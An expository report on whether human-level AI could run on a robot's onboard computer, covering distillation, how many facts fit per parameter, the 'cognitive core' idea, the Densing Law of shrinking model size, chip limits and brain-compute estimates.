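Baumann and colleagues timed 475 queries to Gemini over the network to decide how fast the on-board model had to be. The queries took 10.86 seconds on average, with a median of 9.5. The 4-bit student can generate roughly 400 tokens on the Orin in about ten seconds. The robot's mapping and steering programs need the same GPU, so the researchers limited each decision to half that, about 200 tokens.

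Asking the student to be brief did not meet this budget. Training it on shortened answers met the budget in one case but lowered the success rate to 31.0%. The reward for short answers worked better because it applied during practice, when the simulator also showed whether a short answer still led the robot to its target.

The 4-bit version writes about 40 tokens a second instead of 18, so an average decision of 203 tokens takes about five seconds. Computing time for a whole search fell from 214 seconds for the distilled student to 42 seconds for the final version. Unlike the action models that Bukhari and colleagues tested on Thor, this text-writing planner runs faster after quantization.

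LocalNav shows that, in a narrow task, a small on-board planner can come within about seven percentage points of the best cloud model and be just as quick. The gap might be wider in a test of planning alone. All the models relied on the same map and steering software, whose failures would lower every score, and most searches failed even with Gemini.

The simulator also gave the mapping software the correct name of every object, which a real camera does not. The tests outside the simulator were four searches in one apartment, with a person carrying the equipment, and a demonstration on a four-legged robot.

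### Waymo's driving models

Waymo has used distillation on a far larger scale in its driverless cars. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company first adapts a large general model to three jobs: driving, simulating traffic and judging how well a car drove. The resulting teachers are too big to run in a car in real time and too expensive to run in the cloud for hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo distils each one into a smaller student. The driving student has the same overall structure as the large model, which the company says helps it learn.

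One part of the large model quickly processes data from cameras, lidar (laser scanners) and radar. Another part, a language-and-vision model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, this part can signal that the car should take another route, even if the lane is physically clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that language-and-vision models are too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space. A separate onboard system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

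Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a person at the wheel, which is good evidence that distilled models can do a demanding job in public. The company says its student models keep the superior performance of their teachers, but it publishes no sizes or scores for either, so outsiders can't check how much ability the students lost. The cars also get help from detailed maps and the independent checking system.

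Driving is also only one job, and Waymo specialises its teacher model for it before distillation, so the student doesn't have to learn everything the general model can do. A household robot with human-level AI would need to keep more of the general model's abilities.

### Does the student keep up outside its training?

There is little evidence on other tasks, and most of it is discouraging. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tests self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on one subject at a time and then tested on five. Self-distillation on any of the four science subjects lowered the model's average score on the others by 7.1 to 16.6 points. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of imitation, raised that average by 0.9 to 1.6 points.

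When the training was on the use of software tools, however, distillation slightly improved the other scores. The losses might also differ with a separate, larger teacher. Still, the result shows that a distilled model can do well on the test its developers chose while getting worse at other things.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) suggests that student models may copy the form of a teacher's reasoning more than its substance. It compares models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with the same models before distillation. On a measure of structural similarity, the models were less like DeepSeek-R1 after distillation (average correlation 0.32) than before it (0.39). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and a student could solve problems well in a different way from its teacher.

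The question remains open for LocalNav's student. Baumann and colleagues tested it in buildings it had not seen, so it had not simply memorised the training buildings. They did not report whether it kept the original 4-billion-parameter model's other abilities, or whether it had learned anything from Claude that would be useful for tasks other than searching.

A developer can reduce the problem by distilling from a much wider range of text and situations. But a small student has to cover them all with a limited number of parameters, and the law by Busbridge and colleagues predicts that it will stay some way behind its teacher however much data it gets. The developer therefore has to choose between a student that nearly matches the teacher at a few jobs and one that does many jobs less well. A robot with human-level AI would have to do many jobs well, so it would need a larger student than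 a search robot does.

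## Can reasoning be kept while knowledge is thrown away?

The evidence so far suggests that a model can partly keep its reasoning ability without keeping all its knowledge. Models with a few billion parameters can match far larger ones at competition maths and programming, but they do worse on questions that depend on specialist facts. If a robot could look up such facts instead of storing them in its parameters, it might manage with a much smaller model.

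### How many facts fit into a parameter?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this with as many as 20 million invented people. They drew each person's details at random from lists, so they knew how much information the details contained, and turned them into short English biographies. Picking one of 200 cities, for example, takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits.

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
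|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total per person | | 47.59 |

A trained model may be only fairly sure of a detail, so the measurement also counts partial knowledge. In simplified form:

bits stored = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(1 ÷ probability the model gives the right answer)

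A model that gives the right city a probability of 50% has stored 6.64 of the 7.64 bits, and one that gives it only the chance probability of 1 in 200 has stored none. The model's capacity is the total number of stored bits divided by the number of parameters.

In models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, the capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Reaching that peak took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. The models could also use most of what they had stored. After Allen-Zhu and Li trained them to answer questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

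Rounding the finished models to 8 bits per parameter had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits. So 8-bit parameters made the best use of memory:

| Precision | Bits of fact per parameter | Facts per GB of model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 125 MB |
| 8 bits | 2 | 250 MB |
| 4 bits | 0.7 | 175 MB |

This loss at 4 bits is larger than most tests of general ability show, possibly because these models had no spare capacity to absorb the rounding errors. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding program and suggest that rounding during training may work better.

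*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using text with no facts in it. The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. The models stored more as the researchers added text, up to a fixed limit. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

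One study counts every token of a random sequence, while the other counts only the personal details in a biography, even though the model also has to learn English and connect each detail to a name. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the results, because Allen-Zhu and Li still found about 2 bits when they replaced the biographies with lists of random codes.

The amount of repetition also differed. A model with 6.9 million parameters was full after about 36,000 random sequences, and Morris and colleagues showed it each sequence about 57,000 times. They describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate made "via quantization", but Allen-Zhu and Li measured it before rounding the models' parameters.

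The 2-bit figure is more relevant to a robot, which needs facts it can use. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold at most about 2 billion bits, or 250 MB. That is enough for about 40 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. This is a rough estimate, and a real model would store less because its training text mentions many facts only a few times.

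### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving, wants to build a model that stores very few facts. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how large the core of intelligence would have to be on a self-replicating space probe. Karpathy replied that he could almost imagine "cognitive cores that are very good at even a billion parameters". He thinks people will be able to have a productive conversation with a model of this size in 20 years. It would think much more like a person than current models do, and it would know when it had to look up a fact.

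Karpathy estimated that the best current models have about a trillion parameters, so his core would be a thousand times smaller. He was guessing about a future model and did not claim that an existing model could be compressed that much. Patel expected the core to be even smaller, perhaps tens of millions of parameters within ten years, but Karpathy thought it would take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting".

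He argues that large models use most of their parameters for memory because their training data is so poor. A random page from the internet is mostly rubbish, and a model has to be very big to absorb it all. He would use capable models to filter the data, then train a small model on what is left, probably by distilling a larger one.

Allen-Zhu and Li have some evidence that poor data wastes a model's capacity. When seven eighths of the training text described people who rarely reappeared, the models stored up to 20 times less information about the other people, who each appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the shortfall to a factor of two. But the experiment measured only how many facts the models stored, so it does not show that better data would let a small model reason well.

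Karpathy also thinks people find general patterns because they are bad at memorizing. Experiments by Morris and colleagues fit this idea, since their models began to get better at predicting new text only once there was more training text than they could store. But today's language models already train on far more text than they can store, so making them smaller may not make them much better at finding general patterns.

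A cognitive core would be convenient for a robot. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take up 1 GB, less than a hundredth of Jetson Thor's memory. Thor could generate up to 273 tokens a second with it, compared with 11 for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, if that model fitted in Thor's memory.

### A small model that is good at maths

The best evidence for a cognitive core comes from VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*VibeThinker-3B*, 2026) started with a small open model for programming and trained it on stronger models' solutions. They then gave it maths, programming and science problems and rewarded correct answers. In this second stage, they concentrated on problems the model solved about half the time, because it learns little from problems it always or never solves.

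| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 94.3% | 94.2% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Competition maths (HMMT 2025) | 89.3% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 80.2% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 87.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 70.2% | 82.4% | 87.6% | 91.9% |

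Xu and colleagues explain this pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Problems with checkable answers require the same few skills again and again, such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting mistakes. A small number of parameters may be enough to hold these skills. Broad knowledge can't be compressed in the same way, because every additional fact takes up space.

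The effect of extra thinking fits this hypothesis, since a model can find a mistake in its own algebra by checking it again but can't work out a chemistry fact it never stored. The developers had the model try each problem 32 times, pick out and check five important claims from each attempt, and choose the answer with the most reliable support. This removed 57% of its errors on HMMT 2025 but only 9% on the science test.

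The developers also tested the model on 32 programming problems that were new at the time, from contests held in April and May 2026. Of its 128 first submissions, 123 passed, so it can't have relied only on memorized answers.

All of these results come from the model's developers, who took many of the competitors' scores from other reports. Some of VibeThinker's weakness in science may come from its training, which focused on maths and programming, rather than from its size. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only a third larger, scored 76.2% on the science test but just 84.0% on AIME 2026. Weibo's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model was also strong at maths, but *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it scored 20 to 40 points below the leading models on science questions of this kind.

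VibeThinker-3B also has plenty of room for knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store up to 750 MB of facts, and competition maths requires many theorems and standard tricks. Its scores show that a small model can hold both this kind of reasoning and the knowledge it depends on, but not that the reasoning would work without the knowledge.

Competition problems are also unusual because they state nearly everything that matters. A robot that finds water on the kitchen floor has to work out for itself whether the dishwasher, a pipe or the dog's bowl is the likely cause.

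### Deleting what a model has memorized

A more direct test is to remove knowledge from a model and see what it can still do. This is difficult because a model does not keep its facts in one place. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from models that held nearly as many facts as they could store, the models could lose much more than that layer's share of the facts.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI research company Goodfire found a way to remove memorized text from a model without needing a list of the text to remove. They used OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

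The method relies on the difference between weight changes that affect all text and those that affect very little of it. Suppose one small change makes the model's predictions worse by 1 unit on each of 1,000 texts, and another makes them worse by 50 units on a single memorized text and has no effect on the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the first change makes predictions worse by 1 unit and the second by only 0.05. A low average is therefore a sign that the model uses that part of its weights for something narrow.

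1. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each table of weights (a matrix) that they studied, they recorded which input patterns were strong and which output patterns affected the model's predictions most.
2. They rewrote each matrix as a sum of components, each of which connects one input pattern to one output pattern.
3. They gave every component a score, its importance averaged over all the text: score = strength of the input pattern × sensitivity to the output pattern.
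4. They kept the highest-scoring components until these made up 60% of the total score, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers edited parts of just three of the model's 32 layers, then compared its performance with the original's on open-book and closed-book questions. Open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer, while closed-book questions require the model to rely on what is stored in its parameters.

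| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit almost eliminated recitation and left logical reasoning intact, which supports the idea that one can be removed without the other. It affected rare facts the most: accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

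Merullo and colleagues also edited a small image classifier that they had trained with wrong labels on a tenth of its pictures. It repeated the wrong label for 82% of the mislabeled pictures before the edit and 3.5% afterwards, while its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In this case, memorized material had been hurting performance, much as Karpathy suspects, although the researchers had put it there deliberately.

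The loss of arithmetic is evidence against a clean separation of reasoning from knowledge. In one problem, which asked for the total number of sheep in three cities, both versions of the model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model correctly added these to get 260, but the edited one got 220. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorized its sums or calculated them with a precise method that it used for little else.

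A robot could easily make up for the lost arithmetic, since a calculator program takes up almost no memory. The more serious problem is that nobody could have been sure beforehand that the model would lose arithmetic but keep logic, so a developer who removes knowledge from a robot's model would have to check every skill the robot needs.

The edited model is also no smaller than the original, because its matrices keep their size. Merullo and colleagues only suggest that developers might be able to train smaller models that specialise in reasoning. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the skills the model kept were already weak. For example, it scored 26.1% on the computer science questions of one hard test before the edit and 26.3% after it.

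### Does reasoning depend on examples?

Software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts that it will work. People learn a way of thinking from specific cases and can apply it generally only after they have used it many times. He suspects that these cases may be "load-bearing", meaning that a model that forgot them would also lose the skill.

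For example, someone who has loosened a jar lid under hot water may later think of heating a stuck metal pipe fitting. A model might keep the general rule that metal expands when heated, but without any memory of jars, it may not apply that rule to the fitting.

The experiment by Merullo and colleagues is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because their model lost most of its memorized passages but could still reason. However, the edit left common facts mostly in place, and the examples that teach a general skill are likely to be common. The model had also learned to reason before the edit, so the result doesn't show whether it would have learned without the examples. A robot maker may not need a model that learns without them, because a large model could learn from all the examples and a small one could then learn the skill from it through distillation.

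Goedecke also argues that small models may have weaker abstractions. He says Anthropic's research found that a question about dogs activates only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, but also patterns for "animal" or "pet" in a large one. If good reasoning depends on broad concepts, a small model would be worse at applying what it has learned to new situations. VibeThinker's results do not settle this, since competition maths uses a fairly narrow set of concepts. A household robot needs many more, especially when something unexpected happens.

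### What would a robot know without its reference store?

Looking facts up works well if the model is given the right page. The model edited by Merullo and colleagues kept at least 93% of its performance when it had a relevant text to read. But a robot would first have to detect that it is missing a fact and then find the right page itself. Neither this experiment nor the tests of VibeThinker-3B measured whether a model can do that.

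A robot can look things up without a network connection if it carries the reference text on a storage drive. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words by Allen-Zhu and Li's count, so at six bytes per word its plain text takes up about 27 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive. The robot only has to load the pages it is reading, so the text would not fill the memory that the model needs.

It would then have to rely on its parameters. If a cognitive core lost the same kinds of facts as the edited model, it would still have the facts that glass breaks and stoves get hot, but it might lack information on whether two medicines are safe to take together or how to shut off an unusual boiler. Often the robot could wait or ask someone.

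Some facts are too urgent to look up, however. If a pan of oil catches fire, a robot might reason that water puts out fires and pour some on, which would spread the burning oil. Like the autopilot that mistakes bleach for water, it would have no reason to check first. Karpathy allows for this to some extent. He wants the core to keep some basic knowledge, partly because a model that looks everything up can't think in its head. A robot's would have to include the dangers of the places where it works.

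The robot also has to recognise an object before looking it up by name. Its model therefore needs to store what thousands of things look like, and a text encyclopedia can't replace that knowledge.

A robot with a computer like Thor may not have to throw away much knowledge. At 8 bits per parameter, 100 GB of memory holds 100 billion parameters, which can store about 25 GB of facts at 2 bits per parameter. That is 14 times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of the knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks. The difficulty is speed, because a dense model of this size would generate fewer than three tokens a second on Thor.

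A mixture-of-experts model could avoid most of this slowdown. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, and a dense model could store only 1.3 times as much. If this held at 100 billion parameters, the model could store about 19 GB of facts and generate up to 31 tokens a second on Thor. That is a big extrapolation from small models that saw every fact 1,000 times, but it suggests a bare cognitive core would be most useful for robots with much smaller computers than Thor.

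## How quickly are models of a given ability getting smaller?

The number of parameters needed for a given score on common benchmarks has halved about every three and a half months. If this continued, a model that fits in half of Jetson Thor's memory would match today's trillion-parameter models in less than a year. But small models have improved much less at factual knowledge, and part of their progress on benchmarks may come from training aimed at those benchmarks.

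### Size, training compute and price

AI models are also getting cheaper to train and use, but neither trend shows whether a model will fit on a robot. People often confuse both trends with the fall in size.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a lower estimate, that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. Other estimates are as high as 16 or 60 times a year, but they depend heavily on which models are included.

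Training compute is a poor guide to size because it also depends on the amount of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 10 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, but the smaller model needs only a quarter of the memory. A developer can therefore reduce either a model's size or its training compute without reducing the other.

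*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes this to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. A company can also lower its price without changing the model, by accepting less profit or serving more users per GPU.

The price of using a model can fall much faster than its size. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) report that the price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7.5 cents per million tokens between December 2022 and August 2024, a factor of 267. At their estimated rate of shrinkage, models of equal ability would have become only about 67 times smaller in those 20 months. They attribute much of the difference to better software for running the models.

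### What fits on a desktop graphics card

Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card. The small models reached the same scores 6 to 12 months later.

Epoch assumed about 4 bits per parameter and left room for the KV cache and other software. Under these assumptions, a model could have up to 28 billion parameters on NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090. For each test, Epoch fitted one line to the record scores of the small models and another to those of all models, then measured the average time between the two lines.

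| Test | Average lag of small models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (combines several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag does not show how much smaller the models became, because most companies keep the sizes of their best models secret. Epoch lists a size for one of them, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not confirmed that figure. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored slightly higher on both GPQA-Diamond and LM Arena. If the figure for GPT-4 is right, that is a 67-fold reduction in one year. This is only one pair of models, though, and GPT-4 may have been unusually large for its ability.

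Better hardware also helped, since the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and the RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. In its newer comparison, which has no limit on model size, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the same amount as Thor. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. A model that scores 40 isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one that scores 20, so this may not be the 4.7-fold increase in intelligence that the article reports.

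The article's file sizes are more useful. In October 2025, the best model for this laptop was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which scored 33 and took up 63 GB. By late April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB at 4 bits. These scores are for the full-precision versions, and the article estimates that a 4-bit version usually scores one to three points lower.

The smaller file would be slower on a robot. Qwen3.6 27B is a dense model, so Thor could generate at most 18 tokens a second with it. gpt-oss-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, which would allow about 100 tokens a second. A related Qwen model avoids this trade-off, with a 19 GB file and only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active per token. It scores 43.

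### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the AI company ModelBest, measured the change in size directly. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same score, and its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. The best small models of 2024 had a density of about 3. MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters and did as well as a reference model with 12 billion. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would have matched it.

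The researchers calculated the effective parameters in three steps:

1. They trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on test answers from its size and training data.
2. They used larger, well-trained models to find out what score goes with each loss.
3. For each model they wanted to rate, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from that loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

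They did this for 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, maths and programming. The highest density at any date grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × days + B

With A at about 0.007 per day, density doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral-7B came out, with 35% of the parameters. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports an updated doubling time of 3.5 months, based on 51 models released up to April 2025. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls about 11-fold each year.

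The exact rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is the formula that turns a loss into a size:

effective parameters = ((loss − floor) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

The floor is the loss that a reference model would still have with unlimited parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, and a and α are fitted constants. As a model's loss approaches the floor, its effective size grows without limit. If α were 0.3, halving the remaining gap would multiply the effective size by about ten. A small improvement in a very good model's loss can therefore look like a huge gain in density.

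The law describes new models, not the compression of old ones. Of the several pruned or distilled models that Xiao and colleagues also examined, only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than the model it came from. They suspect that the others had too little training after compression. They attribute the overall rise in density largely to more and better training data. For example, Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion.

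### When would a trillion-parameter model fit on a robot?

At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. Half of Thor's memory is 64 GB, which holds 128 billion parameters, so the model would have to become about eight times smaller. The time this takes is

months = halving time × log₂(memory needed ÷ memory available)

The size has to halve just under three times to fall from 500 to 64. This takes 9.8 months if it halves every 3.3 months and 10.4 months if it halves every 3.5 months.

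Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU caught up with the frontier in 6 to 12 months, which suggests a similar wait. Those models had at most 40 billion parameters, less than a third of what would fit here. Open trillion-parameter models trail the frontier, so a smaller model might match one of them sooner.

Both estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The trends continue. The Densing Law data end in April 2025 and Epoch's in August 2025.
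- The Densing Law also holds for models of about 128 billion parameters. The densest models Xiao and colleagues name have 4 and 9 billion, and they found that very large models tend to be less dense because thorough training would cost too much.
- The trillion-parameter model is as dense as the best models of its time. If it is less dense, the wait is shorter.
- Rounding to 4 bits harms the new model no more than the old one.
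- The files are as small as the formula suggests. Mistral Large 4 takes up about 610 GB at 4 bits, which would add up to a month.
- The other 64 GB is enough for the KV cache, the action layer and the robot's other software.
- The new model uses a mixture of experts. A dense model that filled 64 GB would write only about four tokens a second on Thor. With the same share of active parameters as Mistral Large 4, the limit would be about 90.
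- A developer trains such a model and makes it available to robot makers.
- Benchmark scores reflect the abilities that a robot needs.

The wait depends most on the halving time and the starting size. The table shows it for starting models of 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

| Halving time | From 1 trillion parameters | From 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 10 months | 22 months |
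| 7 months | 21 months | 44 months |
| 12 months | 36 months | 75 months |

In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman said he expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, to run on a single 32 GB graphics card in about 18 months, by late 2027. His forecast is more cautious than the ten-month estimate but involves a smaller computer. He expects this to be a new model rather than a compressed GLM-5.2, and calls the forecast conservative.

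### Do small models really match large ones?

Benchmark scores may overstate the ability of small models. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in everyday use than in its figures.

Microsoft's Phi 4, a 15-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is a clear example in Epoch AI's data. It scored 57.5% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, ahead of the 54% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months earlier. But on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, Phi 4 reached only 1,258 points, compared with 1,340 for Claude and 1,275 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Phi 4 was therefore about six months behind the frontier on GPQA-Diamond but at least a year and a half behind on LM Arena.

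LM Arena has weaknesses too, since users may prefer an answer for its style. The small models were also catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80. But the longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with the suspicion that small models do best on tests their developers can prepare for.

Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by testing only base models, which have not had the final training that turns them into assistants. That training may include material similar to the test questions. They note that many developers now add such material earlier, so the problem remains. Testing only base models also means that the law gives little information about models that reason at length, which can make up for a small size by writing more tokens.

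Broad knowledge is a more serious exception. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If the Densing Law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. They gained about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

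Taken at face value, that small gain would halve the size needed for a given amount of knowledge about every 34 months. An eightfold reduction would take eight and a half years instead of ten months, if it happened at all. This fits the evidence that a parameter can store only a limited number of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes the rise in density on reasoning benchmarks to more efficient use of the parameters that handle language and procedures.

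*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash came out two days apart in April 2026 and scored 46 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek's model has 284 billion parameters, more than ten times Qwen's 27 billion. Qwen's model may be better trained, but the larger one may also store a lot of knowledge that the index barely tests. The ten-month estimate is therefore more plausible for a robot that can look up facts than for one that has to remember them all.

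### The frontier moves too

By the time a robot can carry the equivalent of today's trillion-parameter models, the best models in data centres will probably be better. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score rises about 12 points in ten months, which is one and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

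The model on a robot will always be behind the best AI available. This matters if the robot has to keep up with that AI, but less if it only has to reach human level, which stays the same. If the first human-level model had a trillion parameters and the trends held, robots could carry an equivalent model less than a year later. If it had ten trillion, the wait would be closer to two years.

Small models also depend on progress at the frontier. Epoch lists distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, among the reasons for their rapid improvement. If frontier models stopped improving, small models might catch up for a while and then slow down too.

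The lag may have changed since Epoch measured it. The last frontier model in its consumer-GPU data is GPT-5, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on much newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Are lower precision and better chips nearly exhausted?

Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute for AI writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that he left quantization research in 2024 partly because it was reaching diminishing returns. He had developed some of the field's most widely used methods.

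In an earlier essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers makes a similar argument about chips. A chip has to move data to where it does arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient, but moving data improves more slowly because the resources it takes grow with the square of the distance. A larger memory is also slower, since some of it has to be further away. Chip makers can easily add capacity for arithmetic, but it is useless if the memory can't supply the data. He concludes that digital computing is close to its physical limits. *The End of GPU Scaling*, a podcast in which he debates the question with Dan Fu, summarises his main claim as "GPUs won't improve meaningfully".

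Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replies that developers use only a small part of current chips' capacity. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his argument, leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' theoretical speed, and models in use often reach less than 10%. He expects better software, chips designed together with that software, and training at 4 bits to make AI systems about ten times more efficient. He also says that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of the newest chips.

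Fu's argument is stronger for data centres than for robots. If Thor ran Mistral Large 4, limited memory bandwidth would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle, and better software could not use much of that capacity for a single train of thought. Dettmers describes this kind of limit.

Dettmers also seems largely right about precision. According to the scaling laws for compressed models, a model trained at 1 bit would need only about 1.5 to 2 times less memory than a 4-bit model of equal ability. This would replace at most one of the three halvings and shorten the wait by about three and a half months.

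But the size trend has depended little on lower precision or better robot hardware. The Densing Law measures size in parameters, which lower precision doesn't reduce, and the laptop's memory stayed at 128 GB while the best model it could run improved. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years, or grows only about 30% in ten months.

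The limits could still slow the trend indirectly. Small models have improved partly because developers train them on more data, which takes more computing. If chips stopped getting better, further increases would be harder to afford. Fu's argument suggests that utilization might rise from 20 to 40%, which would double the training the same chips can do, but only once. The supply of public data can also barely keep up with the demands of training, according to Tsinghua University.

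Some gains need neither new chips nor more training. Dettmers worked with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. The model often miscopied function names. When he added a program that replaced each wrong name with the closest real one, the success rate rose to 7%. Making sure the model's commands had closing tags raised it to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%, almost as high as GPT-4o's 25% at the time. A robot's small planning model may make similar mistakes, such as referring to an object by a name that isn't on its map, and ordinary software could correct some of them.

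## What does the human brain suggest about the hardware needed?

The human brain provides human-level control from inside a body on about 20 watts, half of Jetson Thor's minimum power draw. Estimates of the computing speed needed to match the brain range from well below Thor's to several hundred times Thor's. The memory needed is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how compactly a computer could store what an adult knows. All of these estimates assume software that nobody has written.

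### From synapses to FLOP/s

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate the brain's computing power. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) starts from how nerve cells, or neurons, communicate. A neuron sends out short electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels along a branching fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a spike of its own. The parameters of an artificial neural network play a similar role to the strengths of these synapses.

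The main method counts how often a spike reaches a synapse and how much arithmetic it takes to model the effect:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives these ranges:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
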